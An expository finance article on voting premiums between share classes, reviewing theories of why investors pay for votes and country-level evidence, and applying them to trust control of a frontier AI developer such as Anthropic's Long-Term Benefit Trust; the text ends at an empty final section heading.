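# Voting premiums and the market price of separating control from cash-flow rights

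## Share classes, voting rights and the cost of equity

The voting premium is the percentage by which a company's shares with more votes trade above its shares with fewer or no votes. Economists have used it since the 1980s to estimate what control of a company is worth to whoever has it. It now also bears on whether a company that builds frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, can hand control to a trust with a public purpose and still raise money from investors on ordinary terms.

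An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights and voting rights. The cash-flow rights are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys or liquidates the company. The voting rights let the holder elect directors and approve or reject mergers and other large decisions. Under the rule of one share, one vote, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes. This rule is the default in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 212. Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* gives each share one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, provides otherwise. *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* of the same code lets the charter create several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers.

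Suppose a company has 100 shares with equal rights to dividends. Ninety carry one vote each and ten carry ten votes each. The ten high-vote shares carry 100 of the 190 votes, so their holders have 52.6% of the votes with 10% of the capital. The wedge is the controller's percentage of votes minus its percentage of cash-flow rights, which here is 42.6 percentage points. More generally, if a high-vote share has k times the votes of a low-vote share, holders of high-vote shares need just over 1/(k + 1) of the capital for a majority, which is 9.1% at ten votes a share and 4.8% at twenty.

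Non-voting shares widen the gap between votes and capital further. If the ninety shares had no votes, the other ten would carry every vote with 10% of the capital. A charter can create a similar gap by giving the share classes different dividends. The OECD gives the example of a jurisdiction that caps non-voting preference shares at 25% of a company's capital. A company there could stay under the cap by issuing 100 ordinary shares and 33 preference shares, and pay each preference share 27 times the ordinary dividend. The ordinary shareholders would then have all the votes and about 10% of the dividends.

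Share structures with unequal voting rights are old, and they are spreading again. The New York Stock Exchange kept them out from 1940 until the mid-1980s. Of the 52 jurisdictions that the OECD surveyed in 2024, 60% allowed shares with different numbers of votes, up from 44% of a slightly smaller group in 2020, and at least 90% allowed shares with no vote on most matters. *Multi-Class Shares Around the World* (Kim, Matos and Xu, 2018) covers listed companies in 45 countries between 2001 and 2016, excluding banks, utilities and very small firms. About 5% of these companies had classes with unequal votes, and they made up about 10% of market value. Founders and other insiders typically held the high-vote shares. Multiple share classes are far more common among newly listed American companies. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share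 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Measuring the price of a vote

Where both classes trade, anyone can read the premium off the two prices. With PH for the price of the high-vote share and PL for the price of the low-vote share:

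voting premium = (PH − PL) / PL

At prices of 105 and 100 the premium is 5%. This is the right measure when the cheaper share has no votes. When it has some, the plain formula understates the price of a vote, because the low-vote share's own price already includes the value of the votes it carries. Luigi Zingales, an economist who worked on American and Italian voting premiums in the 1990s, used a version that corrects for this. Guadalupe and Pérez-González (2010), in *Competition and Private Benefits of Control*, write it as:

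adjusted voting premium = (PH − PL) / (PL − r·PH)

Here r is the number of votes on a low-vote share divided by the number on a high-vote share. Let C be the value of the cash-flow rights, equal for both shares, and V the value of the votes on a high-vote share. Then PH = C + V and PL = C + r·V. The numerator of the formula becomes (1 − r)·V and the denominator (1 − r)·C, so the adjusted premium is V/C, the value of a high-vote share's votes as a proportion of the value of its cash-flow rights. With prices of 105 and 100 and the common American ratio of ten votes to one, r is 0.1 and the adjusted premium is 5 / 89.5, or about 5.6%. The correction is small in this case, but if the low-vote share had half the votes of the high-vote share, the same prices would imply a premium of about 10.5%. When r is zero, the two formulas give the same result.

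Both formulas assume that the two shares differ only in their votes, but they often differ in other ways. One class may be easier to trade, or closed to foreign buyers. In several countries the low-vote share also gets a larger dividend as compensation, which pushes its price up and hides part of the value of the vote. Bigelli and Croci (2011), in *Am I right or am I right?*, measured this effect in Italy, where companies' charters give non-voting shares an extra dividend averaging 3% of the shares' face value. When they subtracted the present value of the extra dividend from the non-voting share's price, the average premium in their full sample of Italian companies from 1999 to 2008 rose from about 20% to about 36%, and nearly all the negative premiums disappeared. The dividend problem hardly arises in the United States or Scandinavia, where the two classes mostly receive the same dividend.

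A more basic limit is that both share classes must trade before their prices can be compared. Bigelli and Croci cite an earlier count that found 362 American companies with two classes of stock. In 278 of them, only the low-vote class traded, so for most such companies no voting premium can be observed in the market.

Investors may pay extra for a share with a vote, even though a small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything and adds nothing to the dividend. The usual explanation is the private benefits of control, meaning the value that a company's controller can take or enjoy but other shareholders do not receive. A controller might have the company overpay for supplies from another business the controller owns, draw a salary well above the market rate, or trade on inside information. Some private benefits take nothing out of the company, such as the standing that comes with running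 a famous newspaper. If two parties must compete for votes to get these benefits, they may pay for the votes. In *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, Zingales (1995) found support in American data for the view that a vote is worth the extra payment its holder can expect in a control contest, which is a takeover bid or voting fight in which rivals compete to run the company. Researchers therefore read a high premium as a sign of large private benefits.

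### What it costs to sell shares

A company that borrows knows what the money costs, because the loan states an interest rate. Shares promise nothing. Their buyers pay a price today for payouts they expect later, and the cost of equity is the yearly return that makes the two match. If P is the price, D1, D2 and so on are the payouts investors expect in each coming year, and k is the cost of equity, then:

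P = D1 / (1 + k) + D2 / (1 + k)² + D3 / (1 + k)³ + …

If investors expect the same payout D every year forever, the share price is P = D / k, where k is the cost of equity. A $100 share that investors expect to pay $8 a year therefore has a cost of equity of 8%. Analysts can't observe k directly, so they infer it from prices and payout forecasts, or from the returns that similar shares have earned.

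Now suppose investors demand a 10% return on the same $8. The price falls to $80. The company pays nothing extra at that point, and the higher cost of equity affects its existing shareholders only when it next sells stock. Say it has 900 million shares outstanding and needs $10 billion. At $100 it sells 100 million new shares, and the buyers own 10% of the company. At $80 it has to sell 125 million, and they own 12.2%. Four rounds of dilution at those rates would leave the original shareholders with about 66% in the first case and 59% in the second.

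The cost of equity matters more to a company that must keep selling shares, as frontier AI developers must, than to a mature business that pays for its investments out of profits. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as likely to spend its first years on the stock market burning billions of dollars and asking investors for patience. If such a company's voting structure adds a percentage point or two to its cost of equity, its owners pay for that every time it sells shares.

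A share price can also fall without any change in k. If investors expect the controller to divert some of the profits, they lower their expected dividends, the D's, but may still demand the same 8% return on what remains. The company then raises less money per share, although its cost of equity in the ordinary sense is unchanged. A broader measure, the effective cost of equity, would include this loss.

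### Control by a trust or foundation

In most companies with unequal votes, the people with the extra votes also own a good deal of the stock. In a foundation-controlled company, by contrast, a foundation or trust with no owners of its own holds a majority of the votes or appoints most of the directors. It must use that power for the purpose set out in its founding documents, such as supporting a charitable cause, ensuring the survival of the business or pursuing a mission. Some of these foundations and trusts own large blocks of shares and fund themselves from the dividends, while others have no economic stake in the company.

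A dispute over a grocery company established that Delaware corporations could issue stock with votes but no real share in the business. The Cohen and Lehrman families each held half the voting stock of Giant Food Inc. and each elected two directors. To prevent deadlock, they amended the charter in 1949 to create a single share of a new class, which elected a fifth director. It paid no dividends, and in a liquidation its holder would receive only its $10 face value. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, received the share and elected himself. In 1964 he voted it with the Cohens' stock, over the Lehrmans' opposition, to give himself a fifteen-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 non-voting shares. The same day the board made him president by three votes to two. Jacob Lehrman sued, arguing among other things that Delaware did not permit such stock. In *Lehrman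 v. Cohen*, Justice Herrmann (1966) rejected that argument for the Delaware Supreme Court because the statute allowed stock with voting rights only, just as it allowed stock with property rights only.

The case also illustrates a private benefit of control, to the extent that the contract paid more than the work was worth. A share with almost no cash value helped its holder get a job that the holders of the other half of the voting stock did not want him to have.

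Anthropic uses the same legal freedom for a different end. As Lichtenberg reports, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share that carries the right to elect a majority of the board but no economic rights. A founder who controls a company on 10% of its capital loses ten cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs the shareholders, whereas such a trust neither loses from bad decisions nor gains from good ones. It also has no owners who would benefit from anything it extracted. It can, however, have the company give up profit for the sake of its purpose, for example by holding back a product that it considers dangerous.

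### The argument under test

Investors might demand a higher return from AI companies controlled by trusts, but these companies have no long price record to test this. The price gaps between ordinary high-vote and low-vote shares offer indirect evidence, and many of them are narrow. *Dual-Class Stocks* (2023) cites a premium of about 5% from the pioneering American study and about 1% from Switzerland. It adds that since 2014 the non-voting shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have traded at roughly 95% to 105% of the price of the voting shares, so the non-voting shares have sometimes cost more. Premiums in other markets have been much larger, including about 13% in Britain and 80% in Italy. In Guadalupe and Pérez-González's sample of 586 companies in 16 countries between 1990 and 2003, the average adjusted premium was 33% but the median was only 6.8%, because a minority of companies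 with very expensive votes pulled the average up.

From the low figures, an argument for trust control runs as follows:

1. Where high-vote and low-vote shares of the same company both trade, the voting premium is usually small.
2. The premium is the price investors pay for votes, so a small premium means that they place little value on votes.
3. Giving control of a company to a trust deprives investors of voting power and leaves their cash-flow rights intact, so it costs them little.
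4. Investors who lose little have no reason to demand a higher return, so a frontier AI developer can give control to a trust without raising its cost of equity.

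## Theories of why investors pay for votes

The second step of the argument is that the voting premium measures how much investors value votes. Whether it does depends on why investors pay for votes. Since the 1980s, most economists have said that small shareholders pay for votes because they hope to sell them to someone who wants control.

### Contests for control

Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, explain why private benefits of control alone do not make votes expensive. Suppose a vote trades separately from any right to dividends. If only one buyer wants it for the private benefits, its holder will sell at any positive price, because the vote pays the holder nothing. The price rises only when a second party with its own private benefits bids against the first.

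In one example, a company's managers get private benefits worth 1 from running it, and an outside buyer would get 1.1. Half of the votes are enough for control. The managers would pay up to 1 for that half, so the buyer has to pay slightly more than 1, and the vote sellers receive nearly all of the buyer's benefit. If the managers' benefit were zero, the votes would sell for almost nothing, even though control would still be worth 1.1 to the buyer.

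The same reasoning gives a price for ordinary voting shares. Take a company with 50 voting and 50 non-voting shares, each with cash-flow rights worth 1.00. Two rivals would run it equally well for its shareholders, but one would draw private benefits of 10 and the other 6. In a survey of the theory, Burkart and Lee (2007), in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, show that the most a bidder will pay for all the voting shares is their cash-flow value plus the bidder's private benefits:

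- the first rival: 50 × 1.00 + 10 = 60, or 1.20 a share
- the second rival: 50 × 1.00 + 6 = 56, or 1.12 a share

The second rival drops out at 1.12, and the first wins at just above that price. Each voting share earns 0.12 more than a non-voting share, a premium equal to the loser's private benefits divided by the number of voting shares.

Before any contest starts, investors pay only for the chance of one. If they put that chance at 10%, and we ignore discounting for the time until the contest, a voting share is worth 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 extra, and the voting premium is about 1.2%. This is about an eighth of the value of control, which is worth 10% of all the company's cash flows to the rival who values it more.

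The premium is sensitive to each input. If the chance of a contest were 50%, the premium would be 6%. It would also be 6% if the company had only 10 voting shares, because the 6 at which the losing bidder values control would be spread over fewer shares. If the losing bidder valued control at 1 instead of 6, the premium would fall to 0.2%. With only one bidder, it would be zero. Burkart and Lee explain that a lone bidder has to offer what the shares will be worth after the takeover, because small shareholders would otherwise keep them, but doesn't need to offer more. The bidder would therefore pay 1.00 for a voting share, which is also what a non-voting share is worth.

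If one shareholder owns 26 of the 50 voting shares and can't sell them, the other 24 can't give anyone control, so neither rival has a reason to pay extra for them. The chance of a contest and the premium are both zero, even if the majority holder still receives private benefits of 10. If the majority holder could sell, a buyer could still deal with that holder alone, and the small voting holders would share in the payment only if the law or the charter entitled them to the same offer.

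When a company's shares carry unequal votes, the people in charge often have enough votes to block any change of control. Grossman and Hart cite a study by DeAngelo and DeAngelo that found 78 such companies trading in the United States outside the New York Stock Exchange, and this was true of most of them.

Economists developed this theory mainly to determine how a company should distribute its votes. Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, derive conditions under which one share, one vote with simple majority rule is best for society. They also show that an entrepreneur would rather sell the votes and the cash flows as separate securities, if the law allowed it. Grossman and Hart's example suggests that this is because rivals competing to buy pure votes bid away their private benefits, and the entrepreneur can collect the expected proceeds in the issue price.

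When some shares carry no votes, a bidder who would create less total value can win control. Suppose a company has 100 shares. One bidder would produce cash flows of 1.00 a share and private benefits of 6, for a total of 106. A second would produce 0.94 a share and private benefits of 10, for a total of 104. If all the shares carry votes, the first bidder can offer up to 106 and the second up to 104, so the first wins. If only 50 carry votes, the first can offer up to 56 for them and the second up to 57. The second then wins, and each non-voting share is worth 0.06 less than it would be under the first.

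### Whose votes are pivotal

Small shareholders earn money from a control contest only if somebody needs their votes. Zingales therefore made the expected payment depend on the size of the private benefits and the probability that a vote is pivotal, meaning that it helps decide who wins the contest. Simple proxies for these two factors explained up to 30% of the variation in American voting premiums across companies and over time. This is reasonable support for the theory, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

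A vote can be worth far more to a controlling shareholder than to a small one. Hauser and Lauterbach (2000), in *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders*, point out that a small holder can gain from a vote only through a takeover payment, while a majority holder's votes protect private benefits and the power to run the company. In a frictionless market the two values would converge, because majority holders would buy whenever votes were cheap. But majority holders may already have most of their wealth in the company, or may have to agree among themselves before any of them trades. The market price can then differ greatly from what the votes are worth to them.

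*The Pricing of Shares with Different Voting Power* (Rydqvist 1987) uses the Shapley value, an index from game theory, to estimate how much power small shareholders have. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time in random order, the one whose votes carry the coalition past half of the total is pivotal. A shareholder's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal. Rydqvist treated the small shareholders as an "ocean" of countless tiny holdings and divided the ocean's power by its fraction of the votes.

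| Votes of the two large holders | Votes of small holders | Power of small holders | Power divided by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% and 10% | Just under 40% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% and 10% | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 40% and 40% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

Small holders do best in the last case, where they have the fewest votes, because whenever the two large holders disagree, each needs the small holders' votes to win. If one holder has a majority, small holders have no power and the predicted premium is zero.

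Rydqvist tested the index on Swedish shares from 1975 to 1985. It was a significant predictor of premiums only from 1983, when competition for control of Swedish companies had increased. Investors seem to have paid for the chance to be pivotal only once control was contested. Rydqvist's later model, in *Takeover Bids and the Relative Prices of Shares* (1992), derived the premium directly from the probability of a takeover.

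Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), in *The Voting Premium*, see a gap in the power index. Small shareholders may be pivotal as a group, but no single one ever is, and the index does not explain how thousands of them would act together to get paid for their votes.

### Facts that takeovers do not explain

Levit and colleagues reviewed 40 empirical studies and found several patterns that are hard to reconcile with the takeover theory. Premiums appear to be highest in countries where contests for majority control are rare. This doesn't refute the theory by itself, since even a small chance of a very large gain can be worth a lot.

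Higher takeover bids for voting shares do not seem to explain the whole voting premium. Many countries have adopted coattail provisions, which require a bidder to treat all share classes alike. If votes were valuable only because bidders pay more for them, these provisions should eliminate the premium. In a 1996 study by Maynes, a premium of 8.22% fell by only about two percentage points when companies adopted them.

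Levit and colleagues also used seven studies to estimate how much takeovers should contribute to the voting premium. They multiplied the extra price that bidders had paid for high-vote shares by how often companies with two share classes were taken over. The result averaged 6.08%, against an average market premium of 22.49% in the same studies. They call this a rough calculation. It overstates the contribution by ignoring the wait for a takeover and understates it by missing takeovers after the studies ended. In both calculations, takeovers explain about a quarter of the premium.

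Two other patterns have no obvious connection to takeover bids. In 27 of the 40 studies, at least some companies' high-vote shares were cheaper than their low-vote shares, which is hard to explain with a theory of extra payments to voters. Studies that follow the price of a vote through the year also find that it is highest around shareholder meetings, where shareholders usually elect directors and approve proposals. Another puzzle is that estimates of a vote's value based on share lending, or on price changes around the date that determines who may vote, are close to zero.

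### How a premium can arise without a takeover

Levit and colleagues built a model with one blockholder, an investor with a large minority stake, and many small shareholders. It has no takeovers and no controlling shareholder. The shareholders trade shares, then learn public news about a proposal, then vote on it. They all agree on what the news implies, but each adds a personal bias for or against the proposal, which may come from beliefs, politics, tax status or plans to sell soon. A shareholder with a bias of +0.10 votes yes unless the news leads them to expect that the proposal will cost more than 0.10 a share.

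The outcome depends on the median voter, defined as the shareholder whose vote always matches the result. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a proposal needs 50 votes. A blockholder who strongly favours it owns 20 shares, and 80 small holders own one each, with biases spread evenly from −0.40 to +0.40. The proposal needs 30 of the small holders' votes, so the median voter is the thirtieth most favourable of them. That holder has a bias of about +0.10, so the proposal passes unless the news is worse than −0.10.

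Now the blockholder buys ten shares from the small holders who dislike the proposal most. The blockholder then has 30 votes and needs only 20 of the remaining 70 holders. The twentieth most favourable of them has a bias of about +0.20, so the proposal will pass even if the news is as bad as −0.20. If the ten shares had come evenly from supporters and opponents, the median voter's bias would have moved only to about +0.17. Buying from opponents has a larger effect because it removes votes against the proposal as well as adding votes for it.

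This selection happens without any effort by the blockholder. Shareholders who expect to lose the vote value their shares less, so they sell more readily. The example is more extreme than the model, in which all small holders can trade and the strongest opponents sell the most.

The blockholder therefore trades both for the cash flows and to shift the decision. Each additional share costs more than the last, because trading is costly and small shareholders will sell more of their stock only at a higher price. Buying to shift the decision raises the price, and the voting premium is the amount by which the price exceeds that of a share whose trading could not affect the vote. In a version of the model with two share classes, this is the price gap between voting and non-voting shares. The gap lasts only if there is some friction in trading, since traders would otherwise close it by selling the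 more expensive class and buying the cheaper one.

In simplified notation, the model gives:

voting premium = c × m × (S·g − y·h)

Here m is how far one more share moves the median voter, and c is a positive number that depends on trading costs. S is the blockholder's holding after trading and y is the number of shares bought. A small move of the median voter towards the blockholder raises each share's value to the blockholder by g and changes small holders' asking price by h.

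The sign of the premium depends on the bracket. Suppose S is 30 and y is 10. If the blockholder is moving the company away from what most small holders want, g might be 0.02 and h might be −0.01, because the small holders now value their shares less and ask less for them. The bracket is then 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the premium is positive.

A negative premium arises when small holders gain more from the blockholder's buying than the blockholder does. Suppose the blockholder mildly opposes a management proposal, and a minority of small holders oppose it so strongly that the average small holder is more opposed than either the blockholder or the median voter. Every share the blockholder buys makes the proposal less likely to pass, so small holders raise their asking price. With g at 0.01 and h at 0.04, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The blockholder buys fewer shares than if the shares had no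 votes, and the voting share trades at a discount. Earlier researchers often attributed such discounts to thin trading in the high-vote class. In this model, the votes themselves reduce liquidity by making the price rise more as the blockholder buys.

The premium can also be zero when votes matter a great deal. A blockholder with moderate views may need only a few more shares to become the median voter. After that, m is zero, because another share changes nothing. Suppose the first ten shares shift the company's decision to the one the blockholder wants, which raises the value of the blockholder's stake by 5, while the eleventh has no effect. The market price reflects the eleventh share, so the premium is zero even though the blockholder's votes produced a gain of 5.

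The premium also does not reliably measure conflict between large and small shareholders. If all small shareholders have the same bias, the median voter has it too, no matter who sells, so the premium is zero however much they disagree with the blockholder. Levit and colleagues conclude that private benefits, which hurt all small shareholders alike, are unlikely to create a premium in this setting. This contradicts the older practice of treating a high premium as a sign of large private benefits. A higher premium can even accompany better results for small shareholders. For example, if proposals need a two-thirds majority, too many good ones may fail, and a blockholder who favors the proposals partly corrects this by buying votes.

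When a firm has several large shareholders, or blockholders, those who disagree compete for influence and drive the premium up, but the premium disappears if there are enough like-minded ones. *The Voting Premium of Stock*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the model, adds that a blockholder who is selling out can also create a premium by demanding payment for the influence that comes with the shares.

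A model that allows premiums to be positive or negative is hard to refute from the size of a premium alone. Its more specific predictions are that premiums should appear before important votes and in companies whose shareholders disagree with one another. The evidence on shareholder meetings fits the first prediction. The authors accept that takeovers can still account for part of the premium, so both theories may be right about the same company.

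### Small holders' votes when a trust elects most directors

In the control-contest theory, a trust that elects most of the board and can't sell that right is like the holder with 26 unsaleable shares. No one can win control by buying stock, so the small holders' votes lose their premium. In the example, giving control to a trust would lower the price of a voting share from 1.012 to 1.00. On this theory, the old premium measures one cost of the trust, the takeover payments that voting shareholders can no longer hope for. If investors saw a 1% chance that the trust's power would lapse and a contest would follow, a premium of 0.12% would return.

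Rydqvist's index gives the same result for control of the board, since the trust holds all the power and leaves none to the "ocean" of small shareholders. He expected that small shareholders' votes might still carry a small premium in practice under a majority owner, because minority shareholders keep some rights or because ownership might change.

In the model of Levit and colleagues, the voting premium depends on who makes the decision. When the trust's directors decide without regard to who owns the stock, buying shares can't change the outcome, so a vote adds nothing to the price. Ordinary shareholders may still decide other questions, such as the election of the remaining directors or, depending on the charter, a merger. A blockholder can still shift the median voter on these questions, so a premium can survive and can be positive or negative. Levit and colleagues apply their model in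 the same way to companies with a controlling shareholder where a majority of the other shareholders must approve a proposal. They also find a similar premium when managers make the decisions but care what their shareholders want. If a trust's directors listened to voting and non-voting shareholders alike, however, the shareholders' influence would not create a price difference between the two classes of stock.

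All three accounts thus predict a premium from control of the board at or near zero, regardless of how well the trust would run the company. If a trust gave up a fifth of the company's profits for its mission, voting and non-voting shares would both fall in price, and the gap between them would stay small.

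## Price gaps between traded share classes, by country and period

The argument for trust control starts from the claim that voting premiums are usually small, which is roughly right for the United States, where the main studies report averages between 4% and 11%. Premiums elsewhere have been much larger. Investors once paid 45% more for high-vote shares in Israel and about 80% more in Milan. The variation comes partly from differences in the value of control and partly from differences in how researchers measured the gap.

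### Studies of single countries

In the pioneering American study, published in 1983, Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson compared the two traded share classes of 30 companies between 1940 and 1978 and found an average voting premium of 5.4%. Megginson measured premiums in Britain, Rydqvist in Sweden, Chung and Kim in South Korea, Levy in Israel, Smith and Amoako-Adu in Canada, and Zingales in both the United States and Milan. Cox and Roden collected many of these results in *The Source of Value of Voting Rights and Related Dividend Promises* and added a sample of 98 American companies. Kim and Michaely (2018) provide a newer American sample in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, as do Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, which supersedes the 2018 paper.

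| Country | Study | Companies and period | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson | 30 companies, 1940–1978 | 5.4% |
| United States | Zingales | 94 companies, 1984–1990 | 10.5% |
| United States | Cox and Roden | 98 companies, 1984–1999 | 7.7% |
| United States | Kim and Michaely | 105 companies, 1971–2015 | 4.3% |
| United States | Kim and colleagues | 114 companies, 1980–2022 | 5.1% |
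| Britain | Megginson | 152 companies, 1955–1982 | 13.3% |
| Canada | Smith and Amoako-Adu | 1981–1986 | 4.2% |
| Canada | Smith and Amoako-Adu | 1988–1992 | 6.4% |
| Sweden | Rydqvist | published 1996 | 12% |
| South Korea | Chung and Kim | published 1999 | 9.6% |
| Israel | Levy | published 1982 | 45% |
| Italy | Zingales | published 1994 | about 80% |
| Italy | Bigelli and Croci | 1999–2008 | 20.4% |

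These averages are only roughly comparable. Bigelli and Croci's review of methods points out that Lease and colleagues used the plain price gap, while Zingales, Megginson, Levy and Rydqvist corrected for differences in votes or face value between the two classes. The correction matters more in Israel than in the United States because five Israeli low-vote shares usually add up to one vote. At that ratio, a plain gap of 33% becomes an adjusted premium of about 45%.

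Premiums also vary widely between companies. In Kim and Michaely's sample the standard deviation was 13 percentage points, three times the average, even after they dropped premiums of 125% or more. The range within one standard deviation of the average ran from a discount of about 9% to a premium of about 17%.

Cox and Roden looked for the sources of such differences, using August prices from each year between 1984 and 1999. The average premium exceeded 5% in 15 of the 16 years and was highest in the late 1980s, when American merger activity peaked. Premiums were higher for companies with news or rumors of a takeover in the previous year, and lower where insiders had effective control of the votes. Both results fit the theory that investors buy votes in the hope of a control contest. Premiums also rose when companies performed badly. This fits the same theory if weak companies attract bidders,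 but Cox and Roden suggest that outside shareholders may also want votes to press managers to do better.

Holders of high-vote shares had some reason to expect a better price in a takeover. Cox and Roden cite DeAngelo and DeAngelo's finding that high-vote shareholders received a price 83% to 200% higher in 40% of the acquisitions of American companies with two share classes between 1960 and 1980. Bidders bought 43 of the 152 British companies Megginson studied and paid more for the high-vote shares in 37 of those deals. By the late 1990s the practice had become less common in the United States, where advisers to two of the companies Cox and Roden studied found extra payments in only 15% of takeovers.

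### Eighteen countries in one year

A premium per share can mislead when companies have issued different numbers of votes, because the value of control is spread over more votes in one company than in another. Nenova (2003), in *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, therefore measured the value of a controlling block of votes as a percentage of the company's market value. Her sample covered 661 companies in 18 countries in 1997.

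Leduc (2017), in *The Time-Behaviour of Control Value in Canadian Dual Class Firms*, a master's thesis, sets out the calculation. PH, PL and r have the same meaning as in the adjusted voting premium, and NH and NL are the numbers of high-vote and low-vote shares:

control-block value = [(PH − PL) / (1 − r)] × [(NH + r·NL) / 2] / (NH·PH + NL·PL)

The first bracket is the price of the votes on one high-vote share. The second is the number of high-vote shares it would take to hold half of all the votes in the company. Multiplying them gives the price of a bare majority of votes, and dividing by the company's total market value turns it into a percentage.

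The same 5% voting premium can imply different values for control, depending on how many shares of each class a company has. Suppose a high-vote share has ten votes and trades at 105, while a low-vote share has one vote and trades at 100. The price gap of 5 is for nine extra votes, so ten votes cost 5 / 0.9 = 5.56. If the company has 50 shares of each class, half the votes equal those on 27.5 high-vote shares and cost about 153, or 1.5% of the company's total value of 10,250. If it has 10 high-vote and 90 low-vote shares, half the votes cost only 0.5% of its value.

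Two sources give different country figures for Nenova's results. Her abstract puts the value of control-block votes at close to nothing in Finland and close to half of a company's market value in South Korea, after adjusting for the probability of a takeover, the cost of holding a large block, and differences between share classes in dividends and ease of trading. McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights*, a textbook supplement, credits its table to the same paper but lists Finland at −5.0% and South Korea at 28.9%, with Mexico highest at 36.4%.

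The textbook figures are control-block values before those adjustments. *One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), a survey of the evidence, gives almost the same range, from −5% in Finland to 36.5% in Mexico, stated as percentages of the market value of equity. The textbook table also omits the minus sign from the Hong Kong figure, which should be −2.9%. With that correction, the unadjusted values fall into three groups.

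| Control-block value, 1997 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Finland −5.0%, Hong Kong −2.9%, Denmark 0.8%, Sweden 1.0%, United States 2.0%, Canada 2.8% |
| 5% to 10% | Switzerland 5.4%, Norway 5.8%, South Africa 6.7%, Germany 9.5%, Britain 9.6% |
| Above 20% | Chile 23.1%, Australia 23.2%, Brazil 23.2%, France 28.1%, South Korea 28.9%, Italy 29.4%, Mexico 36.4% |

The textbook labels these numbers "premium", but they are in different units from the premiums per share in the first table, and comparing the two makes votes look much less valuable than they are. In a company with equal numbers of shares in each class and a ten-to-one voting ratio, the American figure of 2.0% would correspond to a voting premium of about 7%, well within the usual American range.

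Even in these units, which make the figures look lower, seven of the 18 countries are above 20%. Nenova found that together, the legal environment, law enforcement, investor protection, takeover rules and charter provisions that concentrate power explain 68% of the variation between countries. Control was worth less where courts enforced the law well and takeover rules favored investors, and in companies whose charters gave the controller other defenses. Adams and Ferreira read the charter result as a sign that such defenses substitute for votes, since a controller who can already block a takeover has less need to buy more votes.

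The 68% figure is a correlation from a single year. Countries with good courts also tend to have richer investors, larger stock markets and a freer press, so the figure doesn't show that changing one takeover law would move the premium by a predictable amount. It still fits the idea that votes are expensive where controllers can take a lot from other shareholders.

Nenova treats the value of control-block votes as a lower bound on the controller's private benefits. Sweden illustrates why. Adams and Ferreira cite a survey in which 59% of the Swedish companies had shares with multiple votes, yet estimates of the value of control there are very small. Founding families may value control for reasons that don't transfer to a buyer, such as attachment to a company that bears their name. Outsiders won't pay for that attachment, so the price of a vote doesn't reflect it.

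### Unequal dividends

A survey by Bigelli and Croci shows that the extra dividends that push up the price of low-vote shares vary widely between countries. Non-voting shares receive a minimum dividend of 6% to 8% of face value in Greece and 7.5% in France. In Russia, most non-voting shares are entitled to 10% of the company's profits, and their extra dividend averages about 6% of their market price. If investors expected that extra dividend to last forever and discounted it at 15% a year, it would make up 40% of the share's price.

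German companies generally promise non-voting shares a minimum dividend of 2% to 10% of face value. If a company fails to pay it for two years in a row, the shares gain votes until the company has paid the arrears. Both the dividend privilege and the conditional vote lower the voting premium.

With D for the present value of the extra dividends, Bigelli and Croci's corrected measure is:

dividend-corrected premium = [PH − (PL − D)] / PL

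If the voting share costs 12, the non-voting share costs 10, and the extra dividends are worth 2, the plain premium is 20% and the corrected premium is 40%.

In their Italian sample, this correction raised the average premium from 20.35% to 35.62%. Nenova's formula, applied to the raw prices of the same shares, gave only 1.30%. Their abstract reports 45.58% alongside 20.35% and 1.30%, but the 45.58% comes from a smaller sample that excludes non-voting shares that were partly convertible, very illiquid, about to become voting shares, under a takeover offer or issued by distressed companies.

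The difference between 1.30% and 20.35% seems too large to come from a change of units alone. It arises partly because Nenova's formula gives more weight to discounts than to premiums. If nearly all of a company's shares carry votes and its voting premium is p, the control-block value is close to p / (2(1 + p)). A 30% premium then becomes 11.5%, while a 30% discount becomes −21.4%. Averaged across two such companies, the premium is zero but the control-block value is about −5%. Roughly a quarter of the Italian observations were negative before the dividend correction, and in 2008 the average control-block value was −19.38%.

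Nenova adjusted for dividends in her main results, so her published ranking is still useful. But the unadjusted figures are least reliable for countries with generous dividend privileges, such as Italy, Germany and France, where they probably understate the value of a vote.

American companies offer a smaller version of the same problem. Cox and Roden sorted their 98 companies by what each had promised its low-vote shareholders:

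| Dividend promise to low-vote shares | Companies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| The same dividend | 44 | 11.1% |
| At least the same dividend | 23 | 6.5% |
| A larger dividend | 31 | 3.8% |

Investors evidently believed the promises, although insiders could avoid paying anything extra. Charters that promised low-vote shares a larger dividend often set it at 110% of the high-vote dividend, so a company that paid no dividends owed nothing extra.

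Even so, the 3.8% premium may greatly understate the price of votes. Suppose the low-vote share costs 100 and the high-vote share 103.8, and shareholders expect to receive the company's entire value as dividends, with 10% more going to each low-vote share. The high-vote share's cash-flow rights are then worth 100 / 1.1 = 90.9, which leaves 12.9 for its votes, or 14% of its cash-flow value. This is an upper estimate because the classes in this sample had equal liquidation rights and some of the companies may have paid little or nothing in dividends. The group with equal dividends avoids this problem, and its 11.1% premium is about double the 5% often quoted for the United States. Zingales, however, found that the average premium at equal-dividend companies was only slightly higher than in his whole sample, so the size of the correction remains uncertain.

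### Why a vote can appear to have a negative price

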